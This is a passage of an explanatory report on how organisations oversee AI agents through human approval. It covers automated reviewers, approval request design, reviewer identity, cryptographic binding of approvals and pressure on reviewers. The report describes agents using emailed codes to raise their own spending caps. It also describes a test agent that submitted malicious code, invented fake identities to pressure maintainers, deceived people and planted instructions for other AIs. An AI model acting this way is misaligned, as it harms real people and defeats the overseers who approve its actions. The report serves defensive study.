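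So the model's sorting was better than the final result, which depends on who makes the final decision. If the program had refused all ten actions, no overreach would have gone through, but the user would have had no ride to the airport. Claude Code usually sends a refusal back to the agent, which keeps people from approving by reflex but can leave legitimate work undone.

One objection to automated review is that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. In Claude Code, both are normally Claude models, and in some sessions they are the same model. Suppose the agent mistakes a live customer database for a test copy because of its name. A reviewer with similar training may make the same mistake, and it would then be worst at catching the errors the agent is likely to make. Tests that use attacks invented by researchers might not reveal this.

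The available figures are consistent with that worry but don't confirm it. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of the agent's real oversteps and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. But in most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger and misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Using a reviewer model from a different developer might reduce the number of mistakes the agent and reviewer share, but none of these tests measured how often the two fail together.

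Another objection is that the process is opaque. In most sessions, a refusal names the rule the action broke but includes no written explanation, and nothing prompts the user to look at an action that passes. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they could do little to inspect or control.

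People may also trust the program too much and stop checking for themselves. Yan's participants approved slightly more overreach when an automated reviewer had sorted the actions first, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended running auto mode in isolated environments, partly because the program may not have enough information about the user's systems to recognise a risk.

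Some customers limit what auto mode may approve. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's own site, so they illustrate how firms divide approvals between people and auto mode but are not evidence that the division is safe.

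### More information, more confidence

If a single request shows the reviewer too little, the obvious remedy is to show the agent's whole record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web and lists its steps with summaries and screenshots.

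In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that said the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held two. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several doubted what the agent had done but decided not to check.

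The second study tried three ways to condense the record. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

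For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with links into the full record and compared it with the original display. A new group of 12 used both:

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People recognised errors faster, but with 12 participants, the 95% interval for this effect is also compatible with no difference. The gain in accuracy was too small to mean much. The largest effect was a rise in confidence among people who were wrong, and its interval only just excludes zero.

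The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so false claims got ticks too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to the false confidence. Their participants were judging finished answers and could use a browser. Many redid the task, which a reviewer with a queue of requests is unlikely to do. Still, a reviewer who feels certain has little reason to check a request by phone.

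### What a good approval request contains

Hossain and colleagues tested approval requests by dividing 80 volunteers among four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
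| Also the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, which only rearranged those facts, cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment. The interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so rearranging may do nothing. It also didn't help when the problem ran through several intermediate steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with either arrangement. The analysis was exploratory, and its percentages won't carry over directly to real requests because those are unsafe far less than half the time.

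In the last version, the request about the auditor stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". The agent did not supply that sentence. A separate recorder logs what the agent actually does and tracks where each file came from. A file made from several others inherits all their histories, so the record of sensitive sources isn't lost. If the record is incomplete, the recorder reports the origin as unknown. In a separate test, this monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so roughly one in ten would never have reached the reviewer.

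Together with the other studies, this suggests what a request should contain, though the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others:

- The exact target, such as the file, recipient or account. Tested: adding these details came with fewer unsafe approvals.
- The user's original instruction, for comparison. Tested, but only together with a full log.
- The consequence in plain words. Tested, with a promising but uncertain result.
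- Evidence from outside the agent. Part of the tested design, but nobody has measured its separate effect on reviewers.
- Whether the action can be reversed, and how. Advised: Salerno and colleagues recommend it on the basis of interviews and a survey.
- A safe default if nobody answers. Advised only.

Here is an invented request from the procurement agent that fails on nearly every point:

> The agent wants to run supplier_cleanup.py --apply. Approve or reject?

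A better version would be:

> **Permanently delete 212 supplier records?** On Tuesday, you told the agent to "merge the duplicate supplier records." If you approve, it will delete these records from the live accounts system. Nine belong to suppliers with unpaid invoices worth £31,400 in total. These figures come from a trial run in the accounts system, but nobody has confirmed that the records are duplicates. IT can restore last night's backup in about four hours, but would lose today's other changes. You can open the list of records, approve, hold, reject this deletion, or reject all deletions for this task. If nobody answers by 17:00, the records stay and this request closes.

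A reviewer can now see that "merge" has become "delete" and that nine of the supposed duplicates have unpaid bills. The two kinds of rejection follow a recommendation from Salerno and colleagues. Both are needed because refusing one deletion does not tell the agent whether to look for another way to delete the same records. As with the bank details, the approval should lapse if anything on the list changes.

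For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short veto window, after which silence counts as approval. This would be reasonable for moving a promotional email to the trash but not for permanent deletion.

### Workload, rotation and planted requests

Better requests take longer to read. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer would need about 54 minutes a day for 200 short requests and about an hour and 50 minutes for 200 fuller ones. If the organisation gives her no more time, she will probably go back to skimming. The organisation should therefore work out how many requests a reviewer can read properly and use rules, sandboxing or an automated reviewer to reduce the number she receives.

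A daily limit is sensible, but none of these studies tested one. The catch rate in Anthropic's coding study was lower after fifty requests, which is a reason to worry about long sessions but doesn't show that the limit should be fifty. The organisation also has to decide what happens to requests over the limit. They can wait or go to a colleague, but they shouldn't be approved automatically, because an attacker could then flood the queue to reach the limit and get later requests through without review.

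The advice to rotate reviewers has also not been tested directly on approval requests. Airports move X-ray screeners between positions during a shift because watching a screen for rare threats is tiring, and the same reasoning applies to an approval queue. The replacement has to know the work, though. Someone from marketing who takes over in accounts payable may be alert but still not recognise a suspicious change of bank details.

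Airports also test screeners during ordinary work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. An organisation could similarly insert known-bad requests among real approval requests, much as Anthropic did in its coding study. This is a tested way to measure a catch rate, but it is unknown whether it also improves the catch rate of people who review agents.

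The low-prevalence effect gives some reason to hope that planting harmful requests helps keep reviewers alert. If ten of 1,000 real requests are harmful, adding 40 planted harmful ones raises the share of harmful requests from 1% to almost 5%. That is still far below the 50% at which people did much better in the laboratory, and nobody knows whether 5% is enough to keep a reviewer alert.

Approving a planted request must have no effect on any live system, and the reviewer should learn the result soon afterwards. If she correctly calls the supplier to check a planted change of bank details, the number on screen should reach the people running the test, so that she doesn't alert a real supplier to a fraud that never happened. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted requests has a measured catch rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. That range is too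 wide for ranking individual staff, but pooled results could show whether a team's catch rate falls late in the day or after a change to the request screen.

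## How can an organisation know that the right person gave an approval?

Planted requests can measure how well a reviewer reads, but if she has quietly passed her queue to an agent, they measure how well the agent reads instead.

A ticket marked "approved by J. Okafor" records which account was used to approve it. Someone may have stolen the account's password, or three colleagues may share it to cover holidays. Software may even have created the account. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the technology company Infineo, points out that organisations already give agents accounts in code-review and ticketing systems such as GitHub and Jira, where the agents look much like people. In a small firm everyone may know who is real, but in a large one staff may accept an unfamiliar name without checking. Garcia adds that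 staff could easily hand their jobs to an agent without anyone noticing, in which case both the account and the login would be genuine.

A code sent by email is weak evidence of who gave an approval if the agent can read the mailbox. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models that had a payment task and access to the owner's inbox. Nine of them used an emailed code to raise their own spending cap in at least one run.

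### A register of people and agents

The organisation needs a register of every account that can act or approve, showing whether each belongs to a named person or an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. The approval system can then accept approvals only from people's accounts when human approval is required. If a reviewer uses an agent to sort her requests, the agent should work under its own account so that the log shows whether she or the agent made a decision.

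*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes including this distinction in every record. In the design, which Ganesan has not fully built, the person and the agent hold separate keys. The person signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. Each request the agent signs would then show whether a person approved that specific action or it only falls within the mandate. For example, an auditor could tell whether someone had reviewed a payment or the agent had made it under a three-week-old permission.

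No settled standard exists for this yet. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, were still asking how to tie an agent's identity to a person's for human-in-the-loop approval. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has released a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its project page, lists a draft project description as work still to come. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.)

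### Enrolment and login

Guidance on identifying people is much more developed. NIST (2025) finished an almost four-year revision of its digital identity guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines separate identity proofing, which establishes who someone is, from authentication, which checks at login that the person controls a password or device tied to the account.

Enrolment ties a login key to a known employee. The safest way to enrol a reviewer is in person, with IT staff checking her against the personnel record and registering the key while she holds it. Remote enrolment is riskier. Breckenridge and colleagues warn that an agent could enrol its own key if an activation code appears on a computer it can read. They also want the device holding the key to supply attestation, which is evidence signed by the manufacturer showing that the key was created inside the device and whether it can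 be copied out.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three authentication assurance levels (AALs). An authentication factor is something a person knows, has or is, such as a password, a device or a face.

| Level | What the person proves | Phishing-resistant login | Time before a new login |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | At least one factor | Optional | 30 days (recommended) |
| AAL2 | Two factors | The system must offer it | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle (both recommended) |
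| AAL3 | Two factors, including a key that nobody can copy off its device | Required | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes idle (recommended) |

Phishing-resistant login methods, such as hardware keys and passkeys, prevent an attacker from capturing a reviewer's proof of identity on a fake site and reusing it. The reviewer's device keeps a private key, and the real site holds the matching public key. At login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the site's address, which the browser supplies. If a look-alike page fools the reviewer, the real site will reject the signature she produces there because it covers the wrong address.

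AAL3 is a sensible target for people who approve high-impact actions. It rules out synced passkeys, which copy the private key between a person's devices. For low-risk approvals, a synced passkey is still far better than a password.

Reviewers should also approve high-impact actions only from managed devices, computers or phones whose software and updates the organisation controls. The agent should not run on the same device or have access to its screen, mailbox or browser sessions. Many products run the agent and show the approval prompt on one machine, relying on software restrictions to keep them apart. Breckenridge and colleagues consider this relatively weak, because an agent that gets past the restrictions may be able to supply the approval itself.

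Even a 15-minute idle limit gives a colleague time to use a reviewer's unlocked computer, so the system should ask for the reviewer's key again whenever she approves a high-impact action. NIST describes step-up authentication, in which a logged-in user authenticates again to reach a higher assurance level. This raises the level of the whole session, so an organisation that wants a fresh check for every change of bank details has to require it separately.

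### Lost keys and leavers

Reviewers will eventually lose their keys. If they can regain access by answering two questions over the phone and clicking an emailed link, an impostor can get in the same way, however secure the key was. Breckenridge and colleagues found that approval apps often fall back on text messages, passcode secrets that people can copy, or enrolment from a backup. They accept that these fallbacks may be reasonable for ordinary logins, where easy recovery matters, but not for proving that a person approved an action.

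Their prototype does not handle recovery, and they conclude that any secure recovery method would have to repeat something like enrolment. An organisation can make this necessary less often by registering two keys for each reviewer and locking one away. If she loses both, she should enrol again in person, and security staff should cancel the old keys before the new one starts working. Meanwhile, a colleague can take over her queue, using his own key.

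A reviewer's right to approve should end when she leaves or moves to a job that doesn't need it. If the accounts system keeps a separate list of approvers, the organisation needs to remove her from that list as well as close her email account. In Ganesan's design, when the organisation's login service revokes access, an automatic notice prompts the system that holds the agent's keys to destroy the corresponding ones. A departing reviewer may also have signed mandates for agents, which someone else must renew or cancel. The organisation should keep her public key, marked as retired, because auditors will need it to check the approvals she signed.

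### Binding an approval to one action

Authentication establishes who gave an approval, but not what they approved. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten software frameworks that run agents. By their reading, none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. They could measure whether an approval was tied to a particular action in eight of the frameworks, and four of those allowed the action to change after it was approved.

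A cryptographic fingerprint closes this gap. It is a short code computed from a text (nothing to do with a finger), and changing a single digit of the text gives a completely different code. For the supplier's change of bank details, the text might be:

- **Action:** replace bank details
- **Supplier:** record 4471
- **Old account:** the full number, ending 2207
- **New account:** the full number, ending 8835
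- **Request number:** 90317, valid once
- **Expires:** Wednesday at 17:00

The format has to be fixed, because the same facts in a different order would produce a different fingerprint. Kodathala and colleagues leave the agent's explanation out of the text altogether. The approval then works like this:

1. The accounts system computes the fingerprint and stores it with the text.
2. It shows the reviewer the same details. She calls the supplier, as before, and chooses "approve".
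3. The system puts the fingerprint into the challenge that her key signs. She enters her PIN and touches the key. An ordinary passkey can do this, since it signs whatever challenge it receives.
4. Before changing the record, the accounts system recomputes the fingerprint from the change it is about to make. It checks the signature against her registered public key and confirms that she may still approve, that the deadline has not passed and that the request number is unused.
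5. If everything matches, it makes the change once and keeps the text and signature in the log. Otherwise it refuses.

Some companies collect approvals in a separate workflow tool. The accounts system still needs to do the checks in step 4 itself, because a plain "yes" from the workflow tool doesn't prove that the right person gave the approval.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone alters one digit of the new account after approval | Refused: the fingerprints differ |
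| The agent resubmits the approval next month | Refused: the request number is no longer valid |
| The approval arrives on Thursday | Refused: it is past the deadline |
| The agent signs with its own key | Refused: the register shows that the key belongs to an agent |
| The reviewer left the company an hour before the change | Refused: she no longer has the right to approve |
| The account belonged to a criminal from the start | Accepted |

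The organisation has to catch that last case by calling the supplier. For the other cases, the evidence is good. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway on these principles and tested it in 27,108 scripted trials and on 609 attack cases from an existing test suite. The gateway stopped altered and reused approvals, which always got through when approvals were not tied to actions. They also proved mathematically that, under three stated assumptions, a model of the gateway ties each approval to one action and allows it to be used only once.

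### The EU payment rule

European payment law has applied the same idea since September 2019 under the name dynamic linking. Article 5 of the regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires payment providers to tell the payer the amount and the payee and to generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. According to the regulation's introductory text, reproduced by EU Monitor, remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

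The rule would not have protected the supplier's record, because changing bank details moves no money. By Friday, when the £64,000 payment is due, the code could correctly match a payee whose account number is already wrong. The company therefore also needs to bind the earlier approval, for the change of bank details, to every detail that matters.

Batch payments show why the choice of details matters. *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, quotes text that ties the code to the batch's total amount and the specified payees. On that wording, the code would still be valid if someone moved £10,000 from one payee to another, because the total and the list of payees would stay the same. A company can detect such a change in its own approvals by including each payee's account and amount in the fingerprint.

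### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that somebody used the reviewer's key. A passkey signature also records whether someone touched the device and whether the device checked a PIN or biometric, so it can be evidence that a person was present. It doesn't show that the reviewer understood the request, because her signature is just as valid if she approves the fortieth request without reading it. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that even their strongest form of proof doesn't show that the reviewer paid due attention.

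The person present may not be the reviewer, either. NIST warns that very few technical controls can detect or prevent deliberate credential sharing. A reviewer can't give a program a key that nobody can copy, but she can still lend a colleague her PIN and the device that holds the key.

She also has to be able to trust the screen. A standard passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so she relies on the web page to describe the action accurately. A hardware key without a screen can meet NIST's highest level for logging in, yet it fails Breckenridge and colleagues' test for approving an agent's actions. They assume that the agent may control the reviewer's computer, in which case it could show her one action while she signs another. Devices that pass include a token that banks issue to customers, which has its own screen and buttons. Their prototype phone app, Countersign, also passes,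 but on an iPhone the service cannot verify that nobody has tampered with the operating system.

Few accounts departments need to go that far for every approval. A key without a screen is probably adequate if the agent cannot reach the reviewer's managed laptop and the accounts system generates the page she sees. Kodathala and colleagues found that a second device made no measurable difference in their experiments when trusted software already displayed the action on the agent's own machine. But they acknowledge that the display offers no protection if an attacker takes over that machine. This is a good reason to use a separate device for the largest payments.

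Who writes the description seems to matter more. Fifteen language models acting as automated reviewers caught 30% of attacks without the trusted description and 98% with it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Kodathala and colleagues did not test people, so the effect on human reviewers is unknown.

### Should reviewers have to scan a finger or face?

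Garcia thinks organisations may need a camera, a thumbprint or a hardware key to verify that a real person is present. He also says that tying a work identity to a biometric makes people "exceedingly uncomfortable".

Their discomfort is reasonable, particularly if the employer wants to store the scans, because a reviewer can replace a stolen key but not her face. NIST does not accept a biometric without a physical device, and it prefers the device to do the matching. The employer then receives a signature and confirmation of a match, but never the scan. A camera would collect much more, including images of anyone else in the room, and seems unlikely to add much.

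Breckenridge and colleagues note that only a biometric check at every approval would prevent a reviewer from handing her enrolled device to someone else. This is a stronger guarantee than a PIN, but it is imperfect because many phones let the owner register several fingers, including other people's. An Android phone's hardware can require a scan for each signature and certify that the scan is required. On an iPhone, the service has to rely on the app to require it.

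A hardware key with a PIN is a reasonable default, and reviewers who find a local scan more convenient can choose one. Compulsory scans are hard to justify except for the few actions where a lent key could cause a serious loss. Staff who cannot or will not use scans need an alternative, such as approval by two reviewers with separate keys. Before introducing scans, the organisation should tell staff what the device stores and what the employer can see. It should also ask why reviewers might hand their reviewing to someone else. Someone with 200 requests a day might do so because of the workload, and a finger scan for each request would add to it.

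## How can reviewers be protected from deception and pressure?

The right person may approve a request with her own key because someone lied to her or threatened her job if the payment was late. Security staff use the term social engineering for deceiving or pressuring someone into an act that harms security.

### Where the deception comes from

An outside attacker can target the reviewer directly, without going through the agent. For example, the attacker might phone accounts payable, claim to be the finance director and ask for a supplier to be paid before lunch.

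An attacker can also deceive a reviewer through the agent, for example by prompt injection. A reviewer who would distrust a claim in a stranger's email may believe the same claim in a summary from a tool she uses every day.

Even without an attacker, an agent trying to finish its task may treat a person's refusal as another obstacle and mislead the person to get past it. Until recently, this worry was mostly theoretical.

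While a request is open, the reviewer usually can't tell whether false information came from a caller, a poisoned document or the agent itself, and doesn't need to. For example, calling the supplier on the number already on file can expose a false bank account regardless of who invented it. Security staff do need to know the source afterwards, because they may have to block the caller, remove the document or shut down the agent.

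### OWASP's "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation"

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, places "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" ninth in its top ten for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes it as "confident, polished explanations" that misled people into approving harmful actions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* adds authority bias, the tendency to accept something because it seems to come from an authority. It also includes attempts to extract sensitive information, as well as approvals.

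The training company SecureFlag gives an example similar to the supplier's change of bank details, but in it the manager trusts the agent's convincing explanation and approves an urgent payment without an independent check.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks on the list are not theoretical. They name a real incident for six of the ten categories, but not for this one.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a security vendor's summary of the category, lists these defences:

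- explicit confirmation by a person
- audit logs that nobody can alter
- records of where content came from
- detection of actions that depart from the agent's plan
- screen cues that make high-impact actions look different from routine ones

Requiring explicit confirmation may do little to help, because a reviewer who has been misled into approving a harmful action can also confirm it. The records of origin and the check against the plan look more useful because they can contradict the agent's explanation. PointGuard AI sells products that provide several of these defences but gives no figures for how well they work.

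### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The clearest case of an agent deceiving people without an attacker behind it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

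In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a real open-source software project for part of the challenge. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it, much as a reviewer would. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code, researched the project's maintainers, and created fake identities that it used to press for approval. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems.

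A 24-year-old student publicly warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The agent edited its proposal to look harmless and argued with him. Then another of its accounts posed as a user who had reviewed the code and found it safe. The student didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with an AI model's help, and confirmed he was right. The maintainer rejected the change.

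AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. According to the technical report's summary diagram, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious user tested the code. Had the user run the code on an everyday computer, the test itself could have caused a breach.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.

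The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox to get online. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

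Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The conditions seem to explain how the agents reached real targets, but they don't explain why one model did this so much more than the others. Anthropic later replayed the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

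AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It was also unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October follow-up, examined this in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Reviewers therefore can't treat an agent's correct statement that an action would cause harm as evidence that it will hold back.

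AISI now requires a reason for giving a test internet access. It is adding live monitoring that can block actions, and it says test designers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its assigned task. It also acknowledges that several outcomes were close and depended on human vigilance. A company can apply the same reasoning to its procurement agent, which doesn't need to open new accounts or contact reviewers outside the approval screen.

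### How persuasive is AI?

The fake accounts in the AISI incident failed, but controlled experiments suggest that AI can be very persuasive in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again.

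Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. After the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

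AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

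These results apply only partly to a trained reviewer. The participants were paid volunteers giving opinions on public policy, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. A reviewer in accounts payable has records to consult and a rule about calling suppliers, and an agent's argument can't replace that call. However, the agent has to persuade her only once. The effect on attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. That is reassuring about political opinions, but it doesn't help if the payment went out the same afternoon.

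The experiments give a reason to keep the agent's explanation short and not let it argue back while a request is open. These limits would remove the advantage of saying more, but the agent could still persuade reviewers, since the restricted AI did as well as coached debaters. Nobody has tested these limits with people who review agents' actions.

### Does watching an agent help people notice manipulation?

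A reviewer might also hope that an agent will protect her from manipulative websites, or that she will spot the tricks it misses. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people do eight short web tasks themselves and supervise an agent on another eight. In the supervised tasks, participants watched recordings of the agent and could pause or skip when they disagreed with it.

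People generally avoided manipulative designs more often when they supervised an agent than when they did the task alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. The largest gain was on the ticked box, which 80% avoided while supervising and 33% avoided alone. Yet people reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs when they supervised. They often avoided a trick because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen and missed the rest of the page.

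The agent also accounts for some of the avoidance. When the same agent worked alone, it avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. People supervising the agent did worst on those five tasks, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. Those tasks may have been the hardest, but asking a person evidently didn't ensure that the trick was avoided. The individual percentages are rough because each task had only about a dozen people per condition.

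People do much worse when an attacker has manipulated the agent itself. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each used manipulated agents for three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, even counting those who answered "unsure". A reminder beside each answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work at a suspicious output raised it to 25%. These figures are approximate because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes.

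IT specialists did no better than other users. Their rates were slightly lower under all three kinds of warning, but the gaps were too small to show that expertise does harm. People who noticed something had trusted AI slightly less at the start (3.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 for those who didn't).

Li's participants wanted to finish a task and didn't know they were in a security study, so they are a fair model for someone who reviews her own agent's work between other jobs. A reviewer whose only duty is to look for trouble would probably notice more. The interrupting alert also depends on software to recognise suspicious output, so an attack that the software misses produces no alert.

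### Checking with someone who can't have been fooled by the same lie

In the AISI incident, the two accounts that disagreed with the student both belonged to the same agent. It helped him to stop arguing and test the code. For any claim in an approval request, the reviewer can ask whether whoever wants the approval could have written or altered the evidence.

| Claim | Weak check | Independent check |
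|---|---|---|
| The supplier has a new bank account | Calling the number in the email | Calling the number on file before the request arrived |
| The finance director wants it paid today | Replying to the message | Calling the director through the staff directory |
| These records are duplicates | Reading the agent's comparison | Opening a sample in the accounts system |
| A colleague has already checked | Reading a note in the request | Asking the colleague |

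The reviewer has to place the call herself. An incoming call from a familiar voice doesn't count, because the caller chose the number and the moment. The number on file also needs protection. If the agent can edit a supplier's phone number, an attacker can have the number changed first and the bank account later, so that the reviewer's call reaches the attacker. Changes to contact details should therefore go through the same approval as changes to bank details. A call still can't help if the supplier's own bookkeeper is committing the fraud.

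### Time to think, and fewer ways to reach the reviewer

Pressure usually comes with a deadline. A right to delay lets the reviewer hold a request until, say, the end of the next working day without asking her manager. The manager can take the request to a named senior person, but can't order her to approve it. For actions that can't wait, such as shutting off a compromised account, the organisation should agree on a faster procedure in advance, so that nobody skips the check just because a request is urgent.

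Attackers also need to know whom to pressure. The agent in the AISI incident began by researching the maintainers. A company can leave the names and direct numbers of its payment approvers off its website and use a shared address for the team. It can also hide from its agents which reviewer will receive a request. These measures slow an attacker down but won't stop a determined one, because suppliers already know some of the names and employees describe their jobs online. The other protections therefore need to work even when an attacker knows who the reviewer is.

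### Making refusal safe

A reviewer who suspects that a request is fraudulent may still approve it if refusing would get her into trouble. Suppose a needless hold costs the company £40 in staff time, while approving a fraudulent change costs it £64,000. Holding a request is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 1,600, so the company should want her to hold many requests that turn out to be honest. But if her manager complains about every delayed payment and she has never seen a fraud, she has an incentive to approve them.

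Organisations should not penalise a reviewer for refusing a request in good faith, even when the request turns out to be fine. They can still look for patterns in refusals. A reviewer who refuses a third of harmless requests may need better information or more training, and her manager can say so without treating any one refusal as an offence. The same protection should cover a reviewer who reports an hour later that she approved something bad, because prompt reporting may be the only chance to recover the money.

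A reviewer needs someone to tell when her own manager is pressuring her. She should be able to report it confidentially, meaning that the recipient knows who she is but doesn't pass on her name without good reason. The recipient should be outside the manager's reporting line, perhaps in security or internal audit. If the team has only one reviewer, the manager will guess who complained, so confidentiality has to come with a rule against retaliation.

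### What training can do

Training staff to recognise phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, has had disappointing results in large field trials. Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months and ten simulated phishing campaigns. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual training were no less likely to fall for a simulated message. Training shown to people who had just fallen for one lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Many people closed the training page almost at once.

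*Phishing in Organizations* (2022), an earlier trial by Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun, covered more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that this kind of training didn't make employees more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible, but that employees' reports of suspicious emails were a quick and practical way for the company to detect new campaigns.

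Approving a payment differs from clicking a link in a crowded inbox, and a small team of reviewers could receive much better training than a whole hospital system. Li and colleagues report that over 90% of the participants who perceived the risk said they would be more cautious after the experiment, but they did not measure whether those people later caught more attacks. Until someone does, training time is probably better spent practising the procedure, including the awkward phone call to a director, than studying examples of suspicious wording, because a reviewer who always calls about new bank details doesn't have to recognise the fraudulent email.

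### What a second reviewer adds

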